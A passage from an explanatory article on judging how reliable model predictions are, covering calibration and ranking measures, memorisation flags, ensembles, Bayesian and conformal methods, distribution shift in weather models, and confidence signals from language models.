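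Very narrow bins have the opposite problem and overstate the error. Slightly varying the labels 0.8 and 0.4, which had an ECE of zero, can put each prediction in its own bin. Every bin is then either 0% or 100% accurate, and the ECE rises to about 0.40.

Small samples have a similar effect even with sensible bins. Suppose a signal outputs only 0.8 or 0.4 and is perfectly calibrated in the long run. On samples of ten, with five predictions at each level, chance alone produces an average ECE of about 0.15. The original labels scored the same, so those ten predictions are not evidence of overconfidence. With 1,000 predictions, the average ECE due to chance falls to about 0.016. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows, for a squared version of the measure, that this bias becomes negligible only when there are few bins relative to the sample size. A reported ECE is therefore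 hard to interpret without the number of bins and predictions.

AUROC estimates are also imprecise when errors are rare. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two language models on 99 trivia questions each, and they made nine and eight errors. For DeepSeek Flash, averaging two confidence signals raised AUROC from 0.956 to 0.973, but the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.029 to +0.086.

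Like average accuracy, good overall calibration can hide a subgroup with unreliable predictions, even in a large sample. Suppose the chemist has 100 predictions at 0.8, with 78 of 90 right for familiar compounds and 2 of 10 right for a rare family. Calibration at that level is perfect because 80 of the 100 predictions are right, but accuracy for the rare family is only 20%. Computing the measures separately for each group that matters would show this, but smaller groups have more chance error.

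### When the answer key is wrong

All these measures depend on knowing which answers are right. This is often doubtful for language models, because a program grades their free-form answers by comparing them with an answer key. Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent error by hand. The program had marked "Hazell" wrong because the key listed "James Hazell". In another case the key wrongly listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, and the model had correctly answered eight. Correcting these errors and removing one disputed question raised DeepSeek Flash's accuracy from 86% to 90.9%.

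A correct prediction that the answer key marks wrong looks like overconfidence. In the ten-prediction example, suppose the one error at 0.9 was a mistake in the key. Correcting it raises AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86 and lowers the Brier score from 0.225 to 0.145. ECE stays at 0.15, but the gap in the top group changes sign, from overconfidence to underconfidence.

Using a second language model as the judge does not solve the problem. Estienne and colleagues scored the same answers to 455 trivia questions twice, once by hand and once with Gemini 3 Flash judging the answers that did not match the key exactly. For answers from Ministral-3-8B, the estimated error rate was 36.9% with the automatic judge and 23.7% by hand. The confidence method with the lowest ECE also changed. With the automatic judge, it was asking the model to state its confidence as a number, which scored 0.135. With hand scoring,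 it was asking the model whether its answer is true, which scored 0.063, compared with 0.188 under the automatic judge. These errors are larger than many of the differences papers report between methods.

### Different measures pick different winners

Estienne and colleagues also compared three ways of getting a confidence score from the same model. The first takes the probability the model gave its answer's tokens, the second takes the probability it gives to "True" when judging its own answer, and the third asks the model to state its confidence as a number. These are the hand-checked results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

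| Source of the confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.066 | 0.057 | 0.855 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.813 |
| Stated number | 0.049 | 0.054 | 0.743 |

Each of the three methods scores best on a different measure. ECE and AUROC rank them in opposite orders. With fewer than 30 model errors, the Brier scores are too close to separate the methods.

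Larger comparisons show the same conflict. Xia and colleagues tested ten methods on 11 language models. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, a score computed from the models' attention layers had an average ECE of 0.05 and an AUROC of 0.61. Boosted Prob, a score based on token probabilities, had an ECE of 0.58 and an AUROC of 0.86. Boosted Prob is the better choice for a user who only wants to sort answers for checking, but its scores are badly misleading if read as probabilities.

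*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme case, from a test of 16 methods on trivia answers from Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. A method called Ecc had the best ECE of the 16, 0.41, and the worst AUROC, 0.37. Its ranking was worse than guessing, so it tended to give wrong answers higher confidence than right ones. Ecc still had the best Brier score. All 16 signals were badly calibrated, and the Brier score depends on both calibration and ranking, so a large difference in calibration can outweigh a difference in ranking. The Brier score is proper, which means that a forecaster does best on average by reporting its honest probabilities, but when two signals are both flawed, the one that is better for a given job can still get the worse score.

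Estienne and colleagues argue against using ECE, AUROC or the Brier score to compare confidence signals across systems that give different answers, because each system's signal is scored on a different set of right and wrong cases. A model that makes only blatant errors can have a higher AUROC than a better model whose few errors are subtle.

### Confidence that changes with the wording

A score from one test also doesn't show whether the signal would stay the same if a user phrased the request differently. Meyer and colleagues kept each question and answer fixed and changed only the request for a confidence. One version asked for the probability that the answer was correct, and another for the probability that it was incorrect, which they subtracted from one. Compared with the original request, confidence moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. For between 4% and 9% of answers, it crossed a threshold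 of 0.8, so a user with that threshold would have accepted or rejected those answers depending only on the phrasing.

Confidence was more stable when Xia and colleagues reworded only the instructions, in ten ways. On two data sets, its standard deviation across rewordings averaged between 0.01 and 0.11, depending on the method. Rewording the question itself can change confidence more. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) paraphrased the same sentence and compared the probabilities that models gave to multiple-choice options. The correlation between paraphrases was above 0.7 for one model and below 0.2 for all the others.

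Some of this movement may be justified, since rewording a question can also change the model's answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that paraphrasing lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on one benchmark only from 76.3% to 73.7%. But average accuracy can stay the same while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the paper also uses a stricter measure that counts a question as correct only if the model gets every paraphrase right.

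A signal that ignores the answer can easily be stable. Xia and colleagues simulated a signal based only on how hard each question was. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, although it could not distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. They therefore also measured whether confidence changes when the meaning of the answer changes, and most real methods did poorly. One method scored exactly zero because it uses the model's activations from before the model starts to answer. A high AUROC over many questions can come largely from identifying hard questions, which helps a user decide what to check but not which of two candidate answers to believe.

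### Measures based on the cost of decisions

The chemist wants confidence scores to help her decide whether to use a prediction or measure the compound herself. Estienne and colleagues base their measure on that decision. Using a right prediction carries no penalty, using a wrong one carries a penalty of 1, and rejecting a prediction carries a penalty of γ (gamma), such as the price of a measurement. Someone who treats the stated chance of error as accurate should accept a prediction whenever that chance is at most γ.

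Suppose γ is 0.5, so a measurement costs half as much as an error. Under the labels 0.9 and 0.6, the stated chances of error are 0.1 and 0.4, so the chemist accepts all ten predictions. Four are wrong, and her average cost is 0.40. Under the labels 0.8 and 0.4, the five weaker predictions have a stated 0.6 chance of error, so she rejects them. She pays for one error and five measurements, a total of 3.5, or 0.35 on average. The second set of labels is calibrated and costs her less, although both sets have the same AUROC and risk–coverage curve.

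A developer seldom knows each user's γ. The proposed family of measures, ECUAS (expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems), therefore averages the cost over all values of γ, with weights proportional to γ^(n−1). The number n controls which users count most. At n = 1 all values count equally, and for open-ended questions the formula reduces to something familiar:

ECUAS₁ = error rate + Brier score

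The three sets of labels score 0.625, 0.600 and 0.640, so the calibrated labels rank first and the constant last. At n = 0, the measure gives most weight to users for whom an error is far worse than a rejection. The penalty is then 1 − c for a right answer with confidence c, and 1 − c − ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. A wrong answer has a penalty of 1.3 at confidence 0.6 and 4.6 at 0.99. As n grows very large, the measure approaches the plain error rate.

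Each of these is a weighted average of proper scoring rules, so each is also proper. Including the error rate also makes it possible to compare systems that give different answers, which the Brier score of the confidence alone does not allow.

Which signal scores best still depends on n. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the stated number is narrowly best at n = 1, with 0.113 against 0.121 for token probabilities. At n = 0, token probabilities are clearly better, with 0.213 against 0.503. The proposal replaces an arbitrary choice among measures with a question users can answer: how much worse is a confident error than a rejected answer? But it assumes that users take the confidence literally. As Estienne and colleagues acknowledge, someone who sets a threshold by trial on their own data doesn't need calibrated numbers, and AURC may serve them better.

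### Scoring a memorisation flag

To score a memorisation flag, a tester has to know which examples were in the training data. The tester can be certain only of an example's presence, which does not prove that the model memorised it. Researchers use the term "membership inference" for the task of predicting whether an example was in the training data. A typical flag scores each text, for instance by how well the model predicts it, and reports every text above a threshold as a member of the training data.

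The members and non-members must otherwise be alike, or the flag may detect some other difference between them. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular benchmark that used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. A simple classifier that counted words and had no access to the language model caught 94.7% of the members at a 5% false-alarm rate, because it had learned to tell old articles from new ones. Wang and colleagues instead took a model part-way through its training and used texts it had already trained on as members and texts still to come as non-members. The order of the training data was random, so the two groups were alike. On that split, six published methods had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.51, where 0.5 is chance.

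*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched the two groups on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and text quality. The best methods reached an average AUROC of 0.68, partly because curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other data. Deliberately mismatching the groups changed AUROCs by as much as 0.42.

The cleanest design assigns membership in the training data at random. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran a late stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small language model with public training data. They paired 7,814 documents with others of similar length and difficulty from the same source, and flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair went into the training data. They compared the resulting model with the original, which had been trained on neither document in any pair. The flag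 was the difference between the probabilities the two models assigned to a document.

Someone who accuses a developer of training on a particular document needs a low false-alarm rate, but AUROC averages over every threshold, including ones that nobody would use. The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is therefore more informative. For documents that the model saw once, AUROC was 0.767, but with the threshold set so that 1% of non-members triggered the flag, the score caught only 3.8% of members. An improved version of the score raised that to 8.8%, although AUROC hardly changed, at 0.778.

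Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high when few documents are members, meaning that they were in the training data. Suppose 200 of 100,000 documents are members. The original flag catches about 8 of them and also flags 998 non-members, so fewer than 1% of the flagged documents are members. That share rises to 17% if 5% of all the documents are members, and to 79% if half are. A report on a memorisation flag should state the share of members it assumes, because an evenly split test set makes the flag look more reliable than it would be where members are rarer.

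The single threshold was strict because the model had trained on many scientific papers, so similar papers it had not trained on also got high scores. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of document, the flag caught 52% of posts from the Stack Exchange question sites but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. Those rates are less certain because a threshold that lets through 1% of a small group depends on very few documents, such as the one or two highest-scoring documents among 100 non-members.

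## Estimating uncertainty in classifiers and regression models

A classifier picks a label from a fixed list and gives each answer a score that looks like a measure of confidence. A regression model predicts a quantity, such as a melting point, and usually returns no such score. Developers can adjust a classifier's scores to better match how often it is right. They can also estimate the uncertainty of either kind of model by training it several times, varying its weights, recording its past errors or measuring how far an input lies from the training data.

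### Correcting a classifier's own scores

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a raw score z. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T first:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If three classes have scores of 4, 2 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 87% at T = 1 and 67% at T = 2. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-back cases. This takes little computing, and it leaves accuracy unchanged because the top class stays the same.

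Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, T, so it can correct only the average overconfidence in the held-back cases. If the classifier later receives blurrier photographs and makes twice as many errors, T stays the same. Temperature scaling doesn't help with the squashed insect in the postcode either, because the probabilities of the ten digits still add up to 100% at any temperature.

### Training several networks

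An ensemble is a set of models trained separately for the same task, usually with different random starting weights or different portions of the data. Its prediction is the average ŷ of the M individual predictions f_m, and its uncertainty is their standard deviation s:

s² = Σ (f_m − ŷ)² / (M − 1)

Suppose the chemist trains five networks. For one compound they predict 131, 134, 135, 136 and 139 °C, so the average is 135 and s is about 3. For another they predict 88, 120, 131, 150 and 186 °C, so the average is again 135 but s is about 36. The usual interpretation is that the training data determined the first answer but not the second, so the disagreement between networks measures epistemic uncertainty. This disagreement doesn't include the scatter in the measurements themselves, which the chemist has to add if she wants an error bar.

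Janet, Duan and colleagues (2019) report in *A quantitative uncertainty metric controls error in neural network-driven chemical discovery* that the computation required grows with the number of networks, typically to about ten times that of a single network. They also describe the main failure, in which strong regularisation damps all the networks in a similar way. Their disagreement can then shrink towards zero for compounds very far from the training data, where it should be largest.

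A random forest is already an ensemble of decision trees. Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, trained nine forests on between 100 and 150,000 molecules to predict logP, a measure of how readily a compound dissolves in fat rather than water. In the seven forests with at least 1,000 training molecules, low uncertainties were too low and high ones too high. These errors cancelled out in a standard measure of average calibration, which looked almost perfect. The uncertainties were still somewhat informative, since in the forest trained on the most molecules, the typical error was nearly twice as large for the most uncertain group of test molecules as for the least uncertain group.

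### Treating the weights as uncertain

Bayesian methods replace a network's single set of weights with a probability distribution over many sets. The developer starts with a prior, which describes which weights are plausible before any data is seen, and updates it according to how well each set fits the training data to get the posterior. Running an input through many networks drawn from the posterior gives a spread of answers. Calculating the posterior exactly is infeasible with millions of weights, so every practical method approximates it.

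Dropout gives the approximation that needs the least computation. It is a regulariser that switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, and developers normally turn it off once training ends. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference. A user can therefore leave dropout on, run the same input many times and take the spread of the answers as the uncertainty. Janet and colleagues ran each input 100 times with 8.25% of the units off. The user does not need to retrain the network, but the spread depends on the dropout rate, which the developer may have chosen for other reasons.

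The Laplace approximation estimates how far a trained network's weights could move without spoiling the fit to the training data. It is a bell curve centred on the trained weights. The curve is narrow in directions where a small change raises the training error steeply, because the data determine the weights well there, and wide in directions where the error changes little. Describing it fully takes a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, which means a trillion entries for a million weights.

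Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, avoid that matrix by keeping only the few steepest directions. An iterative procedure, the Lanczos algorithm, finds them from products of the matrix with single vectors, and each product takes one forward and one backward pass through the data. The variance of the weights along direction j is then

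σ_j² = 1 / (βλ_j + 1/σ₀²)

where λ_j is the steepness, σ₀² the variance of the prior and β the influence given to the data. The method draws random weights along these directions, runs the network with each draw and takes the spread of the answers. It adds directions one at a time until its 90% intervals contain at least 90% of a set of held-back cases.

The results depend heavily on β. In the standard Bayesian calculation, β is proportional to the number of training cases, so the variance along a steep direction falls about twentyfold between 50 cases and 1,000. Edeling and Coveney also tried a β that does not depend on the number of cases. On an artificial curve with 50 training points, their version needed 2 directions to reach the 90% target and the standard version needed 31. With 1,000 points, their version still needed 2, while the standard version needed 43 and its average prediction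 became visibly worse. They then used a network with about a million weights to predict the strength of concrete from 1,030 recorded mixtures. Their version needed only three directions, but the standard version's 90% intervals covered only about 60% of the held-back mixtures even with 50.

These results are encouraging for a method that needs so little computation, but the coverage figures are not an independent test, because the same held-back cases were used to choose how many directions to keep. The new β does not depend on the amount of data, so the resulting uncertainty can no longer be used to judge how much more data would help. The method also keeps the directions that the data determined best and drops the flat ones. Networks that differ along those flat directions could fit the training data equally well but disagree about an unfamiliar compound.

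A third test used a network that generates molecules as strings of text. Normally 87% of its strings described chemically valid molecules. The new β cut that share to 69% with one direction, 53% with two and 44% with three, while the standard β hardly changed it. So a setting that gives sensible error bars in regression can make a generator produce far more invalid output. Highfield (2026), who has written with Coveney, adds in *How Science Works* that the method has not yet been shown to detect a chatbot's false statements.

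Related methods build their directions from many stored gradients, each with as many entries as the model has weights. *Compressed Active Subspaces for Scalable Bayesian Inference* (Flynn, Jantre and colleagues, 2026) reduces the memory needed by compressing the weights first.

### Testing how easily a model would accept another label

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one example counted for more in its training, without retraining it. IF-COMP, a method from the University of Toronto and MIT, uses influence functions to measure confidence. Ng, Grosse and Ghassemi (2024), in *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions*, start from a thought experiment. Take a new input, add it to the training set with label y, retrain, and record the probability q_y that the model now gives to y. Repeat this for every possible label. The confidence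 in y is

p(y) = q_y / Σ q

where the sum runs over all the labels. Zewe, in *When to trust an AI model*, illustrates the idea with a medical image that a model reads as a pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung, and that someone then tells it shows an oedema. Suppose training on the image as an effusion gives that label a probability of 0.95, and training on it as an oedema gives that label 0.60. Confidence in the effusion is then 0.95/1.55, or 61%. If the second number were only 0.15, confidence would be 86%.

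The random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues showed that a large network can fit any label. Without a limit on retraining, every q would therefore be close to 1 and every label would get the same confidence. Ng and colleagues prevent this by penalising any retrained model that strays far from the original. They also apply a temperature, because an overconfident original would otherwise make the penalty too strict. They then use an influence function in place of retraining.

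After a one-off calculation on the training data, the method needs one gradient calculation per label. It took 0.016 seconds per image with ten classes and 0.19 seconds with a hundred, which was 12 to 15 times faster than ACNML, an earlier approximation. The formula needs a list of labels to compare, so it suits classifiers but not regression models, such as those that predict melting points.

Ng and colleagues checked the approximation by fine-tuning a photograph classifier on 20 images from each of three sets. The estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with the true values for images like those in the classifier's training data, but the correlation was considerably lower for handwritten digits, so the estimate is less accurate for very unfamiliar inputs. IF-COMP was very good at finding CIFAR-10 training images that human annotators had mislabelled, with an AUROC of 0.97. On CIFAR-100, a similar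 set with a hundred classes, neither IF-COMP nor any other method they tried did better than chance.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to build an interval that contains the true value at a guaranteed rate. It works with any model, but inaccurate models get wide intervals. The chemist would apply its simplest form for regression as follows.

1. Train the model and then leave it alone.
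2. Take n compounds with known melting points that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases. Here n is 19.
3. Compute the model's absolute error on each one and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. For a target of 90%, find the position k = (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. Here k is 20 × 0.9 = 18.
5. Use the 18th smallest error as the half-width of the interval around every new prediction.

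If the three largest errors are 10, 12 and 31 degrees, the 18th smallest is 12, so a prediction of 135 °C becomes an interval from 123 to 147 °C.

This works because, if nothing distinguishes the new compound from the 19 calibration compounds, its error is equally likely to hold any of the 20 places when all 20 errors are ranked from smallest to largest. The new error is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration error when it holds one of the first 18 places, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. Ties can only raise this probability. A target of 99% would require the 20th smallest of 19 calibration errors, which does not exist, so the interval would have to be infinitely wide.

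The interval is guaranteed to contain the true answer with a probability of at least 90% if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. This probability is an average over all the calibration sets and new cases that the same process could produce, so the success rate for one particular set can differ from it. With 19 calibration cases, about one set in 20 gives intervals that cover fewer than 77% of new compounds. With 999 cases, about one set in 20 gives intervals that cover fewer than about 88%.

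The guarantee applies to overall coverage, not to each case or subgroup. Suppose 90% of the chemist's new compounds come from familiar families and the intervals cover 95% of these compounds. If the other 10% come from a rare family and the intervals cover only 45% of them, overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, which still meets the guarantee.

An interval of ±12 degrees for every compound also doesn't help the chemist tell good predictions from bad ones. To get intervals of different widths, she can divide each calibration error by an uncertainty estimate for that compound, such as an ensemble's s, and take the 18th smallest ratio. The half-width for a new compound is that ratio times the compound's s. The guarantee holds even if s is a poor estimate of uncertainty, but the widths are informative only if s is larger where errors are larger.

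For a classifier, the error can be one minus the probability given to the correct label. If calibration gives an error threshold of 0.85, the prediction for a new input is the set of labels with a probability of at least 0.15. A set with one label suggests a clear case, while a set with several labels indicates uncertainty.

### Repairs for distribution shift

Suppose the chemist switches to larger molecules. Her 19 calibration errors came from small molecules, so the new cases are not exchangeable with them and the guarantee no longer holds. The simplest fix is to measure some of the new compounds and calibrate again. This works only if she can afford the measurements and later compounds resemble the ones she measured.

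Weighted conformal prediction reuses the old errors. Each calibration case gets a weight that reflects how much more common such compounds are in the new work than in the old, and the method finds the error below which 90% of the total weight lies. This assumes that only the mix of compounds has changed, not the relation between structure and melting point. The chemist must also estimate the weights, which she can't do for a kind of compound missing from her old data. The total includes the new compound's own weight. If that weight is 3 and the 19 calibration cases have a weight of 1 each, the known errors make up only 19/22, or 86%, of the total. That is less than 90%, so the interval becomes infinite. An infinite interval is a useful flag, because it means that the old errors can't support a 90% claim about this compound.

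Calibrating each group separately gives every group its own guarantee and protects against a change in the mix of groups. The user must know the groups in advance, and each group must keep behaving as before. A 90% target also needs at least nine calibration cases per group, which are hard to get for the rare groups that most need protection.

Another repair is to add a safety margin. If the user assumes that the shift changes the probability of any event by at most 5 percentage points, aiming for 95% coverage guarantees at least 90% after the shift. That limit is hard to justify, because data from before the shift provide no evidence of how large the shift will be.

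When true answers arrive soon after each prediction, as in daily weather forecasting, the method can adjust as it goes. Let α be the intended miss rate, here 0.1, and α_t the rate the method aims for at step t. After each outcome it sets

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t)

where miss_t is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it did not, and γ is a small step size. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the rate from 0.1 to 0.091, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it to 0.101. This needs no assumption about how the data change. However, it guarantees only that the long-run share of misses approaches 10%, so the intervals may fail repeatedly just after a sudden shift.

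### Measuring distance from the training data

Chemists call the range of compounds for which a model's predictions should hold its applicability domain. They often define it by distance, on the assumption that a model is less reliable for molecules unlike those it was trained on. A common representation, the fingerprint, lists the structural fragments in a molecule, and the Tanimoto distance between two molecules is

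1 − (fragments in both) / (fragments in either)

*A hybrid framework for improving uncertainty quantification* uses the distance between a compound and the nearest training molecule as the uncertainty of the prediction for that compound. The distance is the fraction of the two molecules' fragments that they don't share, so if they have 40 different fragments between them and share 30, it is 0.25.

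Such distances take little compute and work with any kind of model, but someone has to choose a cut-off. They also count every fragment alike, even though a long side chain may hardly affect the property while a single atom may change it completely.

Measuring distance in a network's internal space, or latent space, is an attempt to fix this. The method compares molecules by their activations in the last hidden layer, the one just before the output. Heather Kulik of MIT, who led the work of Janet and colleagues, told Chemistry World that the earlier layers remove unhelpful details of the molecule and amplify the important ones. Molecules that differ only in irrelevant ways should therefore end up close together.

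A latent distance d has no units, so Janet and colleagues convert it into an error bar by fitting two numbers, σ₁ and σ₂, to a small set of compounds with known errors:

error variance = σ₁² + σ₂² × d

They tested the idea on transition-metal complexes, which are molecules built around a metal atom such as iron. They trained the network on 1,901 of them to predict the energy difference between two arrangements of the metal's electrons. They then tested it on 116 complexes from a database of experimentally known structures, chosen to differ from the training data. Quantum-chemical calculations provided the correct values for both sets. The average error was 1.5 kcal/mol on the training set and 8.6 kcal/mol on the test set. Test errors varied widely, from no larger than the training average for 24 complexes to more than 20 kcal/mol for 12.

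| Uncertainty estimate | Errors within one standard deviation | Errors beyond two |
|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | 77% | 8% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 44% | 23% |
| Dropout, 100 runs | 37% | 34% |
| Expected if errors follow a bell curve | 68% | 5% |

The ensemble and dropout were badly overconfident. For one iron complex, the network predicted −34.7 kcal/mol when the true value was −1.4. The ensemble's standard deviation was 4.3, while the latent distance gave 17.2. Latent distance was also overconfident for a manganese complex with an error of about 32 kcal/mol, where its error bar was 9.4 and those from the ensemble and dropout were below 3.

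This comparison gives latent distance an advantage. The researchers fitted σ₁ and σ₂ on about 20 complexes from the unfamiliar test set, so only latent distance was calibrated to the size of errors on such complexes. They did not rescale the ensemble's spread. Multiplying it by a constant fitted on the same 20 complexes might have closed much of the gap. Over the whole test set, latent distance correlated with the size of the errors only about as strongly as the other two.

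A further result doesn't depend on that fitting. Janet and colleagues trained another network on 5% of QM9, a collection of 134,000 small organic molecules, and used each signal to select predictions with an average error of at most 3.5 kcal/mol. With latent distance they could keep more than 4,200 molecules, which is only about 3% of the test set, but with the ensemble they could keep only 74. This suggests that latent distance was much better at picking out the safest predictions.

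The advantage of latent distance may depend on how much training data the network had. Rasmussen, Kulik and colleagues tested it on networks that predict logP. After training on 10,000 molecules, the rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error was −0.04, so latent distance was useless for finding safe predictions, although its very highest values did mark larger errors. Four other samples of 10,000 gave similar results. With 150,000 molecules, the correlation rose to 0.17. Simulations showed that even perfectly accurate error bars with the same range would have reached only 0.24, because the size of a single error is partly luck.

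Latent distance can also help choose what to measure next. When Janet and colleagues added the ten complexes with the least certain predictions to the training data and retrained the network, the average test error fell from 8.6 to 7.1 kcal/mol. Leaving those ten out of the test set without retraining lowered the error only to 7.7, so the retrained network had also improved on other complexes.

### When the data change

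Ovadia and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made the standard comparison of uncertainty estimates under distribution shift. They trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on photographs with increasing blur, noise and other corruption. Every method became less reliable as the corruption grew. Good calibration on clean images did not predict good calibration on corrupted ones, and temperature scaling lost much of its benefit. Ensembles remained the most reliable overall, even with as few as five networks.

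Ng and colleagues repeated this kind of test with 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity. At the mildest level all the methods performed about equally, and at the next an ensemble of 30 networks was the best calibrated. From the third level on, IF-COMP had a lower calibration error than the ensemble, dropout, temperature scaling alone and several other methods. All the methods, including IF-COMP, became much worse when the corruption made the images very coarse.

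In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied a shift that matters in practice, the arrival of a storm stronger than any in the training data. They used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats that step to make longer forecasts. They trained one version on the full weather record for 1979–2015. For another, they removed every training sample that contained a Category 3, 4 or 5 cyclone anywhere in the world. For other versions, they removed such storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. They then tested the versions on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023.

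The version trained without strong cyclones did not extrapolate from weaker storms and could not forecast the Category 5 ones. The model did better when strong storms were missing from only one ocean in the training data. The research group's envfluids site describes promising signs that the model can learn from strong storms in one region and forecast them in another.

In the study's 2024 preprint, all the versions were about equally accurate on global weather, so the usual score did not reveal the problem. Sun and colleagues did not test reliability flags, but the flags described above would have trouble here too. If an ensemble were trained on the reduced data, all its networks would lack the same storms and could agree on a forecast that is too weak. Conformal calibration on years without strong cyclones would include none of the large errors that such storms cause. Even a distance measure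 could miss the problem if the forecast starts while the storm is still weak, because the input then resembles the training data and only the outcome is new.

Newer weather models produce many possible forecasts instead of one, and the spread of these forecasts indicates how uncertain the prediction is. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three such models on 178 cyclones, with about 50 forecasts per storm. One of them, FGN, combines four separately trained networks and adds random variation within each. For about 90% of the 41 storms they could score in 2025, FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than the leading physics-based ensemble did.

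The same models tended to forecast peak winds that were too weak up to intermediate lead times, and the spread of their forecasts was miscalibrated. Chalumeau and colleagues checked the spread by finding where the true value ranked among the sorted forecasts. Every rank should be equally likely, as in conformal prediction, but for these models the ranks were not. Part of the wind error may come from the training data, ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that itself underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones.

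Results for other extremes are better. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, 2026) found that AI models forecast record-breaking heat more accurately than the physics-based ensemble in every region, missed fewer records and were better calibrated for extreme values. They argue that many earlier reports of failure came from comparing single forecasts that aimed at different quantities. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports that probabilistic AI systems lead on most variables, even for values beyond local historical records.

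That is consistent with the cyclone experiment, because a temperature can break the record for one place and still be common in the training data from somewhere hotter, whereas Sun and colleagues removed a whole class of events worldwide from the training data. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* investigates whether this kind of transfer between regions is possible for the extreme rainfall in Dubai in 2024. The weakness in predicting cyclone strength also seems fixable with the right data. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, a model trained on both general weather data and a dedicated cyclone database predicted storm strength better than specialised regional models did.

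### What each method can flag

None of these methods shows that a model has recalled its answer. A distance measure would even rate the mistyped melting point of aspirin as the safest possible prediction, because aspirin is at distance zero from its own row in the training data. IF-COMP comes closest to an exception because it can find some mislabelled training examples.

| Method | What it needs | What it can flag | What it cannot flag |
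|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Held-back cases and one fitted number | Ambiguous inputs of a familiar kind | Unfamiliar inputs, or a rise in errors after a shift |
| Ensemble | Several trainings | Inputs on which separately trained networks disagree | Errors that all the networks share |
| Dropout | One network trained with dropout, run many times | Answers that change when some units are off | Many large errors on unfamiliar inputs |
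| Laplace approximation in a few directions | A trained network, its training data and held-back cases | Answers that change with small shifts in the weights | Disagreement along the directions it leaves out |
| IF-COMP | A trained classifier, its training data and a calculation for each label | Inputs for which another label would fit easily, and some mislabelled training examples | Errors in regression, or human labelling errors in its hundred-class test |
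| Conformal prediction | Held-back cases exchangeable with the new ones | The range of answers that reaches a chosen average success rate | Which case or subgroup falls outside it, or an unannounced shift |
| Distance in input space | A meaningful description of each input and a cut-off | Inputs unlike any in the training data | Errors on familiar-looking inputs |
| Distance in latent space | Access to activations and some cases with known errors | Inputs unlike the training data in ways that matter to the network | Errors close to the training data, or most errors when the network had too little data |

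## Getting a usable confidence from a language model

Most confidence methods for classifiers and regression models assume that the output is a single number or a label from a short list. A language model outputs free text, in which many wordings share one meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) points out that token probabilities mix uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the phrasing. A model can therefore put nearly all its probability on one answer and still give each wording of it a low probability.

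The probability of a whole answer y to a question x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.81 and a ten-token answer 0.35, even if they mean the same thing. Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities gives 0.9 for both, but then filler words can hide a doubtful one. Suppose a ten-token sentence gives the year of a treaty, with a probability of 0.3 for the year and 0.99 for each of the others. The mean is 0.88, although the model would usually have written a different year.

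Token probabilities can still rank short answers well. When Estienne and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, token probabilities had a higher AUROC than the two methods that question the model. But some companies do not disclose these probabilities.

### Asking the model

One way to get a confidence is to ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability it gives to "True". This replaces an open question with a choice between two labels, so it no longer matters that the same answer can be worded in many ways. Another way, which works with any chatbot, is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage.

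The confidence percentages that language models state are often uninformative. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found that stated confidence and accuracy had a correlation of −0.09 for ChatGPT-5 and −0.07 for Gemini 2.5, neither distinguishable from zero.

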